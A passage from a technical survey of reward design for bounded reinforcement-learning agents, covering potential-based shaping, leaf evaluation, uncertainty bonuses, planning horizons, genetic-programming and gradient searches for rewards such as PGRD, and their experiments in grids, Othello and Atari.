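Wiewiora's equivalence with starting values, which limited the use of shaping in the Boxes experiment, has a short proof. Take two Q-learners with the same experience. The first receives the shaping reward. The second doesn't, but each of its starting entries for a state s is higher by Φ(s). The first learner moves its entry Q(s, a) in proportion to the error

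r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Rearranging the terms gives

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

which is exactly the second learner's error. Both learners therefore change the entry by the same amount, and their tables continue to differ by Φ(s) in each state. Since this difference is the same for every action in s, both learners also rank the actions in the same way.

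### The corridor with potentials

Unlike the bonus for leaving S, potentials can help the shallow planners in the corridor without trapping the deep ones. Suppose the designer gives S a potential of 0, A a potential of 8, B a potential of 9 and the end of the task a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, the rewards become:

| Action | Objective reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take in S | 1 | 0 | 1 |
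| Go from S to A | 0 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Return from A to S | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Return from B to A | 0 | −1.08 | −1.08 |
| Finish in B | 10 | −9 | 1 |

A planner that looks one step ahead takes the action with the highest total, so it goes to A, then to B, and finishes. Deeper planners do the same. The round trip from S to A and back is now worth 7.92 − 0.99 × 8 = 0, so deeper planners gain no net shaping reward by going back and forth. At every depth from 1 upwards, the agent earns 10 in three steps, which is the minimum.

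These potentials are rough guesses. The true optimal values are 9.801 in S, 9.9 in A and 10 in B. Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal values as potentials when the designer knows them, though a designer who knows them has already solved the task. With these values as potentials, the best action in every state has a shaped value of exactly 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead.

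A poorly chosen potential can make a bounded agent do worse, even though it preserves the optimal policy. Suppose A has a potential of 12 and every other state has 0. A planner with depth 1 moves from S to A for a reward of 11.88. In A its two moves tie, so it picks one at random. From B, returning to A is worth 11.88 and finishing is worth 10, so it returns. It never finishes and earns nothing, whereas it earned 1 with the objective reward. An unlimited planner would still finish, as the theorem guarantees.

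### Scoring the last state of a plan

Potential-based shaping is another form of an old method used in game-playing programs. Since Shannon's work on chess in 1950, programs that can't search to the end of a game have searched a fixed number of moves ahead and then scored the positions they reached. Sorg calls this a leaf-evaluation heuristic, because the last positions are the leaves of the search tree.

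For a planner that looks d steps ahead, the cancellation of potentials gives

shaped return of a plan = Σ γᵏ Rᴼ(sₖ, aₖ, sₖ₊₁) + γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀),

where the sum runs from k = 0 to d − 1. The last term is the same for every plan that starts in s₀, so it doesn't affect the choice. What remains is the objective reward along the plan plus a score for the last state. Every leaf evaluation therefore has an equivalent shaping reward, and the reverse is also true.

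Sorg uses an example to prove that the preferences a designer can express with general rewards strictly include those that leaf evaluation can express, so a designer who is free to choose any reward gains nothing by also adding a leaf evaluation. In the example, two plans of equal length lead from the same start to the same final state by different routes and collect the same objective reward. A leaf evaluation must rate them equally because it depends only on the final state, but a reward can favour one route over the other.

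Designing the reward has no advantage over designing the leaf evaluation when a planner's only limit is its depth. Such a planner computes exact averages over all possible outcomes up to depth d, so scoring the leaves with the true optimal values makes its plan optimal. A reward can beat the best leaf evaluation only if the planner also makes errors inside the tree. Practical planners do make these errors, because they can't examine every outcome.

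Sorg studied two such planners. Sparse Sampling examines only C randomly drawn outcomes of each action, so its estimates are noisy. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates makes a state look better than it is. For example, if two actions are both worth 0, but the planner estimates each at +1 or −1 with equal probability, the higher estimate is 0.5 on average. This error builds up with every level of the tree.

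UCT, the other planner, simulates complete runs up to its planning depth and estimates a move's value by averaging all the runs that included it. Early runs are made before UCT has identified which later moves are good, so a move that is excellent when followed correctly may get a poor average because many runs went wrong after it. A leaf score is added too late in the run to correct this error, whereas a reward can be applied at any step.

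### Marble Maze and Othello

The Marble Maze is a five-by-five grid with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for falling into a pit, and both return it to the start. In the tests of Sparse Sampling, 20 per cent of moves slipped sideways, and the planner sampled two outcomes per action. Sorg compared general rewards with leaf evaluations, using a gradient search called PGRD to adjust both while the agent ran. He also included leaf evaluations learned from the objective reward by a standard value-learning method.

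At depths 1 and 3, the agent earned more with general rewards than with either kind of leaf evaluation. Leaf scores also helped less as the search deepened. With the true optimal values at the leaves, the agent did better at depth 1 than at depth 3. For UCT, Sorg removed the slipping, which made outcomes certain and left only the errors from poor early runs. The agent simulated 100 runs for each decision. It again did best with general rewards, coming close to optimal behaviour at every depth tested, from 1 to 15.

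However, the maze also favours general rewards because the reward table had an entry for every combination of state, action and next state, while the leaf table had only one entry per state. At depth 1, a reward table this large can list which action to take on each square. Near-optimal behaviour at that depth may therefore mean that the gradient search found a good policy and stored it in the reward, with little help from planning.

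The Othello experiment is a better test because both methods used the same 64 features. Othello has roughly 10²⁸ positions, far too many to store in a table. Each feature recorded whether a square held a black piece, a white piece or none. The general reward scored the board after every move, whereas the shaping reward scored the change in the board, so only the score of the last board in a plan affected the choice of move. The agent played black against a fixed opponent that planned to the same depth with the objective reward.

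- At depth 2, the general reward did no better than leaf evaluation. Plans of two moves leave little room for the route to matter.
- At depth 16, it beat every leaf evaluation tested. Against the depth-2 opponent, this agent scored about 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for a depth-2 agent with leaf scores learned from self-play.
- At depth 32, the best general reward and the best leaf evaluation were statistically indistinguishable. Sorg suspects that 100 simulated runs are too few for plans of that length, so the estimates were too poor for either method to repair.

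The general reward therefore had a clear advantage at only one of three depths. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns the best reward in a set that contains every leaf evaluation, and the Othello rewards were found by an imperfect search of a narrower set.

### Bonuses that the agent pays back

Many later agents receive an exploration bonus, often called intrinsic motivation, that depends on what they have already seen. The original shaping theorem doesn't cover such bonuses because its potential depends only on the current state. Extending the theorem has been error-prone. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 method for converting arbitrary rewards into shaping rewards. In 2022, other researchers proved that this method preserves the optimal choice only for the first action of a run.

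Their own method pays the exploration bonus as usual until the last step of an episode and then subtracts everything the agent has received, adjusted for discounting. If Fₙ is the bonus at step n and the episode has N steps, the last step brings

−Σ γⁿ⁺¹⁻ᴺ Fₙ, with n from 0 to N − 2.

The final subtraction cancels any bonus the agent collects from step t onward. It also repays the bonuses collected before step t, but the agent's next action can't change that amount. The optimal policy is therefore the same as without the bonus, provided that no bonus depends on actions the agent has yet to take.

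With γ = 0.995 and an episode of 640 steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a deduction of about 25 on the last. Because the deduction can be this large, Forbes and colleagues also tested versions that subtract the average bonus at each step, and versions that cancel each bonus with a deduction one or ten steps later.

The environment was DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. The agent received a bonus of α/n for its n-th visit to a position within an episode, and visits with and without the key were counted separately. With α = 0.02 and a discount factor of γ = 0.995, the agent can increase its return by stalling. Near the goal, one step of delay reduces the return by 0.005, while a second visit to the same square adds 0.01 and a third adds 0.0067.

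| Bonus | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 2.88 million | 60.5 |
| Repaid at the end | 1.67 million | 51.8 |
| Repaid after ten steps | 1.50 million | 37.1 |
| Repaid after one step | 2.62 million | 36.3 |

The last three rows of the table are for the versions that subtract the average bonus. Without that correction, the agent that repaid at the end never converged. Even with it, after 10 million steps of training, this agent needed about 15 more steps per episode than the agent that repaid after one step. The theorem doesn't rule out this gap, because it covers only the optimal policy, which is the same for both agents.

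How well these bonuses work depends on the learner's limits. A perfect planner would foresee that the bonus will later be deducted and ignore it from the start. Forbes and colleagues delay the deduction so that the bonus can guide exploration before the learner connects the two. When they made the task easier by lowering γ to 0.99, the agent whose bonus was deducted at the end learned more slowly than the one with the ordinary bonus. They suggest that the slower agent may have learned to ignore the bonus too early.

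### A bonus for uncertainty

Sorg also derived a reward from a specific limit on the agent's planning. The agent holds a belief, which assigns a probability to every world it might be in, and updates it correctly after each step. Ideally the agent would also consider how each action might change what it knows, but this is usually impossible because the number of future beliefs is huge or infinite. It instead averages all the possible worlds into one mean model and plans in that model as if it would never learn anything more.

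Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.6. A second lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. In the mean model the second lever gives 0.5, and the model leaves out the value of learning which reward it actually gives, so the bounded agent never pulls it. With γ = 0.99, pulling the first lever forever is worth 60, while trying the second lever once and then keeping the better one is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 60 = 79.7.

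Sorg's bonus compensates for this omission by paying the agent for actions whose consequences it is unsure about:

bonus = β₁ σ_R + β₂ √(Σ σ²_T(s′)).

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the action's expected reward under the agent's belief. The second term sums, over all next states s′, the variance of the probability of reaching s′ under that belief. For the unknown lever σ_R is 0.5, so any β₁ above 0.2 makes the agent try it. After one pull the agent knows the lever's reward, and the bonus disappears. The bonus measures the agent's ignorance rather than the randomness of the world, so a lever that the agent already knows gives random rewards gets no bonus.

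The derivation uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its mean. The probability of a deviation of at least η is at most σ²/η². Setting η to σ/√ρ makes this probability at most ρ. The true reward of an action is thus within σ_R/√ρ of the believed one with probability at least 1 − ρ, and a similar bound holds for the transition probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so an error of η in each of S transition probabilities can change an action's value by at most γSη/(1 − γ). Adding up these possible errors gives the coefficients

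β₁ = 1/√ρ and β₂ = γS / (√ρ (1 − γ)).

With a bonus this large, the agent is unlikely to underestimate a state's value, so it doesn't overlook good options. When it chooses an action whose value it has overestimated, it gains experience that corrects the estimate.

Sorg turned this reasoning into a bound on the number of poor decisions. Let C(s, a) be the number of times the agent must try action a in state s before the bonus becomes negligible, at most ε(1 − γ)²/4. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the agent's policy is within 4ε of optimal on all but

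O( [Σ C(s, a) / (ε(1 − γ)²)] ln(1/δ) ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) )

steps, where the sum covers all states and actions. The theorem assumes that the prior belief is correct and that experience in one place never increases the number of tries needed elsewhere. It also assumes that the agent can solve the mean model completely, so it doesn't cover an agent that is short of planning depth as well.

The main advantage is that C depends on what the agent already knows. If the agent knows that its world is deterministic, one try of each action in each state is enough. If it starts with a standard prior that treats every state and action separately, the bonus after n tries is proportional to 1/√n. Strehl and Littman proposed a bonus of that form in 2008 without reference to Bayesian beliefs. Under Sorg's result, such a bonus compensates for planning with a mean model.

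Kolter and Ng (2009) proved a related theorem for the same standard prior and a known reward function. Their bonus is proportional to 1/(n + 1), so after 99 tries it is a hundredth of its original size, while a bonus proportional to 1/√(n + 1) is still a tenth. Sorg bounds the time until the agent acts almost optimally for the world it is in, whereas Kolter and Ng bound the time until it acts almost like a perfect Bayesian planner, which stops exploring once it expects another try to lose more reward than it gains.

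### The Chain and the Wumpus

Sorg compared these bonuses in two worlds. One, the Chain, has five states in a row. One action moves the agent forward and earns a reward of 1 at the far end, while the other earns 0.2 and returns the agent to the start. Each action has the other's effect with probability 0.2. The optimal policy earns 3,677 in 1,000 steps.

In Hunt the Wumpus, adapted from an old computer game, the agent explores a dark cave of 16 squares. A monster hides in one of them, and each square has a 0.2 probability of containing a pit that is deadly to the agent but not to the monster. The agent smells a stench next to the monster and feels a breeze next to a pit. It has one arrow and receives a reward of 1 for killing the monster and -0.01 for all other steps. Each episode has a new cave, so the agent learns nothing useful from dying.

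| Method | Chain, return in 1,000 steps | Wumpus, return per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-based bonus | 3,465 | 0.508 |
| Bonus proportional to 1/√n | 3,462 | 0.291 |
| Bonus proportional to 1/n | 3,430 | 0.293 |
| Mean model without a bonus | 3,078 | 0.266 |
| BOSS | 3,003 | 0.183 |

The Chain results are for the standard prior, under which the variance-based bonus and the 1/√n bonus are nearly the same. All three bonuses clearly help, but their scores are too close to rank, given standard errors between 20 and 50. When Sorg gave the agents the prior knowledge that a single slip probability applied to every state and action, even the agent using the mean model without a bonus earned 3,642, which left almost no room for improvement.

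The difference between the methods is much clearer in the Wumpus results. With 500 episodes, the standard error of each score should be no more than about 0.02, so the lead of the variance-based bonus is too large to be luck. A breeze in one square changes the agent's belief about several others, and the variance-based bonus changes with that belief. A count-based bonus rewards any action that the agent hasn't tried in its current situation. When Sorg made that bonus large, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions that taught it nothing, such as turning in circles.

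BOSS, an alternative method without a bonus, samples several possible worlds from the agent's belief and lets the planner choose the most favourable one in each state. In the cave, the BOSS agent turned and shot on the first step because the monster was in front of it in one of the sampled worlds.

The theorem doesn't explain the agent's success in the cave. It limits the number of mistakes, but a single mistake can be fatal there. After the agent falls into a pit, every policy is equally good from its current state, so nothing it does counts as a further mistake. The theorem also requires a much larger coefficient than the one that worked best in the cave. For a world with five states and two actions, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, it requires a β₂ of about 31,000. The best value in the cave, which has many more states, was 0.24. Sorg took the form of the bonus from the theorem but had to find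 its size by trial.

### Shorter horizons for inaccurate models

In most of the examples above, planners did no worse by looking further ahead. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) proved that a planner with an inaccurate model can do worse by looking further ahead. They also gave the agent a different objective from the designer's, but they changed the discount factor rather than the reward function. The agent plans with a discount factor, γ, that is lower than γₑ, the one the designer uses to evaluate it.

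Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has estimated its model from n tries of each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's loss compared with the optimal policy is at most

[1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ)] + 2x/(1 − γ)², with x = √( ln(2SAP/δ) / 2n ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions. P is the number of policies that are optimal for the agent's rewards and γ under at least one set of transition probabilities.

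The first part is the loss from neglecting distant rewards, and it vanishes when γ equals γₑ. The second part is the loss from errors in the model. It grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead, because a longer plan uses the faulty model more often. P also grows with γ. An agent that maximizes only the next reward has essentially one possible policy, while a far-sighted agent chooses among many and can pick one that looks good only because of chance errors in its data. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a flexible model fits the noise in a small sample.

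With H = 1/(1 − γ) and Hₑ = 1/(1 − γₑ), the bound becomes Hₑ − H + 2xH². If P stays fixed, the bound is smallest at H = 1/(4x), or at Hₑ if that is shorter. Because x is proportional to 1/√n, four times as much data doubles the best horizon, up to Hₑ. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues on small random worlds, the best discount factor also rose as the agent received more data.

The bound is too loose to guide the choice of actual settings. In a world with ten states and two actions, reducing x to 0.01 takes about 68,000 tries of each action in each state. With γₑ = 0.99, the best horizon is then 25 steps, and the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 87.5 out of a possible 100. The bound explains why a shorter horizon can help, but a designer would still have to find the right horizon by experiment.

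The theorem also covers only errors that disappear with more data, unlike the false assumption in the model of the Windy World bird.

### Limits without a theorem

Sorg proved that for any policy with random choices, there is a reward that makes a certain kind of planner follow it. The planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and chooses better-looking actions with higher probability. The result holds even if the planner's model is wrong, but the reward may have to encode the policy itself.

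Designers work with much smaller sets of rewards, and none of these theorems predicts how much of the performance gap such a set can close. Inverse recency, which helped the bird without memory, and the penalty for model error both came from intuition. Designers can't yet calculate the best weight for either feature from an agent's planning depth or memory size. Sorg had to find those weights by simulation, and the theorems don't account for the computation that search requires.

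## The cost of finding a good reward, 2010 to 2016

The search for the best reward in Boxes took 108 billion simulated steps for each setting of the learner, while the agent that uses the reward runs for only 10,000 steps. A thousandth of that computation would have given the agent 108 million steps of practice, probably enough to learn the task from the objective reward alone.

The search also grows quickly with the number of quantities in the reward. Sorg's grid for Fish-or-Bait had 59,319 candidates for three quantities, and a similar grid for ten would have had about 8 × 10¹⁵.

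Bratman and colleagues point out that a resource-intensive search can still be worthwhile if the reward stays in use for long enough. Natural selection spreads the resources it uses over many generations in this way. A designer who builds a single machine needs a search that uses fewer resources, or evidence that the benefits of the search justify the resources it uses.

### Evolving a reward program

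Genetic programming searches over small computer programs. It starts with random programs and scores each one. Higher-scoring programs are more likely to be used to make the next generation, either by copying a program with random changes or by combining parts of two programs. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to Hungry-Thirsty. Each program took a description of the agent's state and returned a number, which the agent received as reward. A program's score was the fitness that agents achieved with it across grids with different food and water locations.

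The programs ran in a system called PushGP, in which instructions take their inputs from a stack of numbers and put their results back on it. A hypothetical program might read:

thirsty, −0.04, multiply, hungry, −0.01, multiply, add.

The first instruction puts 1 on the stack if the agent is thirsty and 0 if it isn't, and the next two multiply that number by −0.04. The program then does the same for hunger with −0.01 and adds the results. It returns −0.05 for an agent that is hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for one that is only hungry, the same values the exhaustive search of 2009 found. A mutation could change −0.04 to −0.037, a value a coarse grid would skip, or replace "thirsty" with the agent's position.

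With hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward led to higher fitness than the best reward from the exhaustive search. Niekum attributes this to the finer choice of numbers. Adding the agent's two coordinates multiplies the number of situations by 36, which would have made an exhaustive search infeasible. With the coordinates, the evolutionary search was behind for about ten generations, then found a slightly better reward than it had without them. When Niekum added two or four random numbers as irrelevant inputs, progress slowed relatively little. However, these progress curves show the best fitness found so far, which never falls and which lucky evaluations can inflate.

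In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) suggested that the search might be especially useful when tasks vary from life to life, when the environment changes during a life, or when lives are short. According to W. Langdon's notes in a bibliography of genetic programming, the improvement was statistically significant but seemed slight in an unchanging environment and larger with changing environments or short lives. This fits the earlier experiments, because an agent with a long life in a stable world has time to learn without help. A short 2011 summary by Niekum, Spector and Barto refers readers to the full report for results.

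Genetic programming uses simulated lives more efficiently than trying every candidate reward function, but it still needs separate lives to score each candidate. Sorg also objects that such methods ignore the agent's structure. They treat the agent as a black box that maps a reward function to a fitness score, even though the designer wrote the agent's program.

### Tracing fitness back through a life

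A designer who knows the learning rule can calculate how a small change in the reward would have changed the agent's behaviour. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) does this for SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. The reward changes the Q-values, the Q-values change the probabilities of the actions, and the actions determine fitness. After a life ends, the method works backwards through it one step at a time, multiplying these effects together. This produces a gradient, a list of numbers showing how slightly raising each entry in the reward function would affect fitness. The designer can use it to adjust all the entries at once after a single life.

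The gradient-based method ran for 30 lives in Boxes. Dabney and Barto then compared the reward it produced with others in 30 sampled environments. Agents using this reward collected a total of 13,833 units of fitness, compared with 13,374 for the reward from the 2009 exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple reward for eating. If these totals cover all 30 environments, the averages are 461, 446 and 395 per life.

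The gradient-based reward had only a small lead over the exhaustive-search reward, which Singh and colleagues had tuned for a different learner. It also worked well in some arrangements of the boxes and badly in others. Even so, it matched the older reward and took a tiny fraction of the time to find. In Hungry-Thirsty, the method needed over 100 rounds, which still took minutes rather than hours, but its reward did slightly worse than both the exhaustive-search reward and the simple one.

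The method needs some success to start from, because a lifetime in which the agent never eats gives no gradient. Such lifetimes occurred often enough in Hungry-Thirsty that Dabney and Barto had to add random jumps between reward functions. The gradient also tends to explode or vanish when calculated back through a long lifetime. From 2018 onwards, researchers returned to differentiating through a learner's updates, using deep networks.

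### Adjusting the reward during a life

The Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD) does not need separate lifetimes to test reward functions. Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed it for agents that plan, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. A planner uses a fixed calculation to turn a reward function into behaviour, so the numbers in the reward function are also parameters of the agent's policy. The agent can therefore improve them with standard methods for improving policies.

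The reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(s, a), where a feature φᵢ might be the objective reward or the time since the agent last visited a place. The aim is to find weights w that increase the objective return.

An ordinary planner always takes the action with the highest planned value Q. A small change in the weights then usually changes nothing, and occasionally it switches the agent abruptly from one action to another. PGRD instead uses a softmax, which makes better-looking actions more probable:

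μ(a | s) = exp(τQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(τQ(s, b)).

The sum covers all available actions b, and a larger τ makes the agent choose the action with the highest planned value more often. Any change in a planned value now shifts the probabilities slightly.

The next step is to find how the planned values depend on the weights. For a plan of n steps,

∇Qₙ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ∇Qₙ₋₁(s′, b∗), with ∇Q₀ = 0,

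where b∗ is the best-looking action in s′ and ∇ stands for the list of derivatives, one per weight. Each entry in ∇Q has a simple meaning: it is the discounted amount of one feature that the plan expects to collect. If a plan expects to collect 3 units of a feature, raising that feature's weight by 0.1 raises the plan's value by 0.3.

The chain rule then gives the relative change in the probability of the chosen action:

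∇μ(a | s) / μ(a | s) = τ [∇Q(s, a) − Σ μ(b | s) ∇Q(s, b)].

The bracket compares the features the agent can expect to collect under the chosen plan with the average over the actions it might have chosen. If the chosen plan is expected to collect more of a feature than average, raising that feature's weight makes the same choice more likely next time. The conference paper leaves out the factor μ(b | s) inside the sum, and Sorg's thesis gives the correct form.

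Finally, the agent has to learn whether its choices served the designer. It keeps a fading record z of recent choices, called an eligibility trace, and makes two updates after every step:

z ← ξz + ∇μ(a | s) / μ(a | s),

w ← w + α(rz − λw).

Here r is the objective reward the agent has just received, and α is a learning rate. ξ (at least 0 and less than 1) sets how quickly the influence of old choices fades, and λ pulls the weights slightly towards zero. The agent plans with its own reward but learns the weights from the objective reward r alone.

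Suppose the agent in the opening example's corridor plans one step ahead with τ = 1, and its only adjustable weight is the bonus for "go" in S, which starts at 0. It compares 1 for "take" with 0 for "go", so it goes with probability 0.27. If it takes the 1, z is −0.27 and the bonus falls by 0.27α. If it goes, z is 0.73. With ξ = 0.9, the trace has faded to 0.59 by the time the agent has walked straight to the end and received 10, so the bonus rises by 5.9α. The increases are less frequent than the decreases but much larger, so the bonus grows on average. As "go" becomes nearly certain, the bracket shrinks towards zero and the bonus grows more slowly.

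PGRD can do most of this computation while it plans. For each branch of the plan, the agent computes a list of derivatives along with the usual value. The computation per step therefore scales with the planning depth and the number of states and actions just as ordinary planning does, and it grows only linearly with the number of weights. Sorg and colleagues tested a reward with 324 weights, for which an exhaustive search over just two values per weight would have had about 10⁹⁷ candidates.

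### What the convergence proof covers

Sorg and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the weights converge to the stable equilibria of

dw/dt = ∇̃U(w) − λw,

where ∇̃U is the method's estimate of the gradient of the objective return. At such a point, the pull towards a higher return balances the pull towards zero. This is typically near a local optimum, so a better reward may exist elsewhere. The estimate is close to the true gradient when ξ is close to 1.

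The proof requires several conditions:

- The learning rates αₜ must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number, and λ must be above zero.
- The agent's model must stay fixed, and the environment and the agent's memory must have finitely many states.
- For any fixed weights, the long-run frequency of each situation must not depend on where the agent started.
- The agent must never reach weights at which its probabilities have no derivative, as can happen when two plans tie exactly. Almost all weights satisfy this.

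The experiments relaxed some of these conditions. Sorg and colleagues kept α constant, set λ to zero, and let the agent learn its model in two of the four experiments. The proof supports the general approach but doesn't guarantee those results.

### PGRD with birds and an acrobot

The first three experiments used a version of the foraging grid with three corridors, in which one move in ten fails. A bird that looks seven steps ahead can always include the visible worm in its plan, so it gains nothing from a new reward. Sorg and colleagues tested depths from 1 to 7 and, in this first experiment, started each bird with the objective reward. (Their paper numbers the depths from 0.)

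With the 324-weight reward, which had a separate weight for every observation and action, birds at every planning depth approached the best possible return within about 5,000 steps. With a compact reward based on how recently the bird had visited a place or taken an action there, birds with planning depths of 4 to 6 reached the best return faster, but shallower birds levelled off below it. The compact reward has few weights to learn, but a very shallow planner can't turn it into the right behaviour.

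At planning depth 1, the agent never uses its model, and PGRD becomes OLPOMDP, an existing method by Bartlett and Baxter that adjusts the agent's policy directly. With the 324-weight table, such an agent stores its policy in the reward, as a shallow planner could in the Marble Maze. Birds that planned deeper learned faster in this experiment, so planning provided a benefit that direct policy learning lacked.

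The second experiment reversed that advantage by giving the bird a fixed, wrong model with no walls between the corridors. Birds at every planning depth still approached the best return, as Sorg and colleagues had predicted, because the large reward table can compensate for any error in the model. But learning took more than ten times as long. Deeper planners learned more slowly, and the bird that ignored the model learned fastest. A designer who knew the model was this bad would have done better to drop the planner than to use the reward to compensate for the model's errors.

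In the third experiment, the bird couldn't see the worm until reaching it, and its model again predicted food that wasn't there. With a fixed objective reward, planning did more harm than good. With the compact recency reward and PGRD, birds improved slightly at planning depth 1 and much more at greater depths, so the faulty model was useful here, but only with a better reward.

The last experiment used the acrobot with a perfect model. The state is continuous, so the agent couldn't plan far enough to compute the best action. The reward features included the joint angles and velocities and the height of the tip. PGRD improved the return at planning depths 1 and 7, and the agent did better at depth 7. As in the earlier acrobot experiment, the height feature may account for some of the improvement.

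The agents adjusted their rewards within one life, but Sorg and colleagues also tuned the learning rate α and the parameter ξ separately for each depth. They tested learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² and six values of ξ in separate simulations. PGRD thus replaced a search over many reward weights with a far smaller search over two settings, but that search still took many lives.

### When the agent pays for the search

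An agent that adjusts its own reward has less time for planning. Bratman and colleagues asked whether such an agent would do better to spend all its time planning with the objective reward. They distinguished weak mitigation, which requires only that a better reward exists, from strong mitigation, which also counts the time the agent takes to find it.

The definition of strong mitigation compares two families of agents under the same budget B. Let A(θ) be a conventional agent with settings θ, such as its planning depth, and let CA(θ) be the same agent with an added component, the critic C, that searches for rewards. The critic strongly mitigates the agent's limits at budget B if

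max 𝔼[U(h)] over CA(θ) that cost at most B > max 𝔼[U(h)] over A(θ) that cost at most B.

Each side may use its own best settings, so the conventional agent can spend the time it saves on planning more deeply.

Suppose that, in the corridor, planning to depths 1, 2 and 3 takes 1, 2 and 4 milliseconds, and a critic that finds the bonus adds 1 millisecond. With a budget of 3 milliseconds, the conventional agent can plan only to depth 2 and earns 1. An agent with a critic can earn 10 once it has found the bonus, so the critic is worth the time it takes. With 4 milliseconds, the conventional agent can plan to depth 3 and earns 10 from the start, so there is no reason to build a depth-2 planner, even though the bonus would still help one, which is weak mitigation.

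Bratman and colleagues call their design the nested optimal reward and control architecture. The critic is a reinforcement learner whose actions are reward functions, and the objective reward measures how well it chooses them. The actor, an ordinary planner inside the critic, uses whatever reward the critic supplies. The critic can use any of several learning methods, including PGRD.

Another critic, called AtEase, chooses from a finite list of rewards. It keeps each reward for more than a few steps before comparing results, because the agent may at first still be where the previous reward led it. If the average return under every reward settles in finite time, the agent will, with high probability, eventually do almost as well as one that had the best reward on the list from the start. The number of steps needed grows no faster than a polynomial in that settling time, the required accuracy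 and other properties of the task.

The first test used a small foraging grid. Each corridor had an endless supply of food worth 0.01, and one also had a meal worth 1 that moved after the agent ate it. AtEase selected from 125 rewards. Agents that planned five steps ahead earned more objective reward over 20,000 steps with every critic tested than with the objective reward alone. This test left open whether the advantage would remain if both kinds of agent had the same computing time per decision.

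| Task and planner | When the nested agent did better |
|---|---|
| Small foraging grid, planner that examines all outcomes | below about 0.22 ms per decision |
| Larger grid with pits, UCT with a correct model | below about 8 ms |
| Larger grid with pits, UCT with a learned model | at every budget tested |
| Grid with dark rooms, UCT with a wrong model supplied | below about 2 ms |
| Grid with dark rooms, UCT with a learned but wrong model | at every budget tested |
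| Taxi task with a correct model | below about 4 ms |

The thresholds show that reward design strongly mitigates the limitations of agents with tight budgets. In the small grid, a conventional planner that looked 11 steps ahead behaved optimally, and planning more deeply was better above a budget of about 0.22 milliseconds. The results with learned models are partly due to better exploration, because the reward features encouraged agents to visit places they knew little about, which improved their models.

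In the taxi task, the agent picks up a passenger and delivers them to one of four places. No single reward suited the whole trip, so AtEase did poorly. A critic that used Q-learning did better because it could choose a different reward for each situation, in effect setting a series of subgoals. This critic failed when the planner was still learning its model. Bratman and colleagues suggest this may have been because the planner kept changing, so the same reward no longer led to the same behaviour.

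Othello was the largest test. The agent used UCT with PGRD and had one reward weight for each square of the board. It played a fixed opponent in 12 trials of 30,000 games each. At the largest settings, searching for a reward nearly doubled the time per decision. On both the standard board and a six-by-six board, the PGRD agents still did better than conventional agents that used the same time for more or longer simulated games.

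These comparisons account for the computation used in the search for a reward more fully than the earlier ones, but the conventional agents were rather weak rivals in one respect. When they had a fixed model, they learned nothing from one decision to the next, while the nested agents accumulated what they learned in the reward weights. The experiments therefore don't separate the benefit of learning from experience from the benefit of storing what was learned in a reward. A fairer test could let a conventional agent spend the critic's share of the time learning a leaf evaluation. Sorg's Othello agents with learned leaf scores were rivals of that kind, and general rewards clearly beat them at only one of three planning depths.

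The budget covers computing time per decision but not the number of games. The conventional Othello agent plays at full strength from its first game, while the nested agent has to play games to improve its reward. If an agent will play only 50 games rather than 30,000, its designer needs to know how many games the nested agent takes to outperform the conventional one.

### Bonuses learned from the screen

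In all these searches, a person chose the features, such as recency or the height of the acrobot's tip. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) instead used a neural network to learn features from the images of 25 Atari video games. The planner was UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, with the game emulator as its model.

The objective reward was the change in score, reduced to +1 for a gain and −1 for a loss. A convolutional network, a kind suited to images, received the last four screens and produced a bonus for each possible action. The planner used the sum of the two:

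agent reward = change in score + network output.

For each decision, the agent simulated 100 runs of 100 frames each. It chose a new action only every fourth frame, so each run contained 25 choices.

PGRD needs to know how each simulated reward affected the agent's choice. UCT makes this easy, because the value of an action is an average over the runs that started with it. A reward h steps into a run counts for γʰ/n, where n is the number of runs that began with the same action. If the agent then chooses action a, the effect of that reward on the logarithm of the probability of a is

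(1 − μ(a)) γʰ / n for runs that began with a,

−μ(b) γʰ / n for runs that began with another action b.

Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, uses these effects to calculate a direction in which to change the network's weights. The objective rewards that follow in the real game determine whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one.

The original PGRD was too noisy for so many weights, and the network could diverge. Guo and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting a running average b from the objective reward, so that the trace is multiplied by r − b instead of r. Only unusually good or bad rewards then change the network much. They updated the weights only at the end of an episode.

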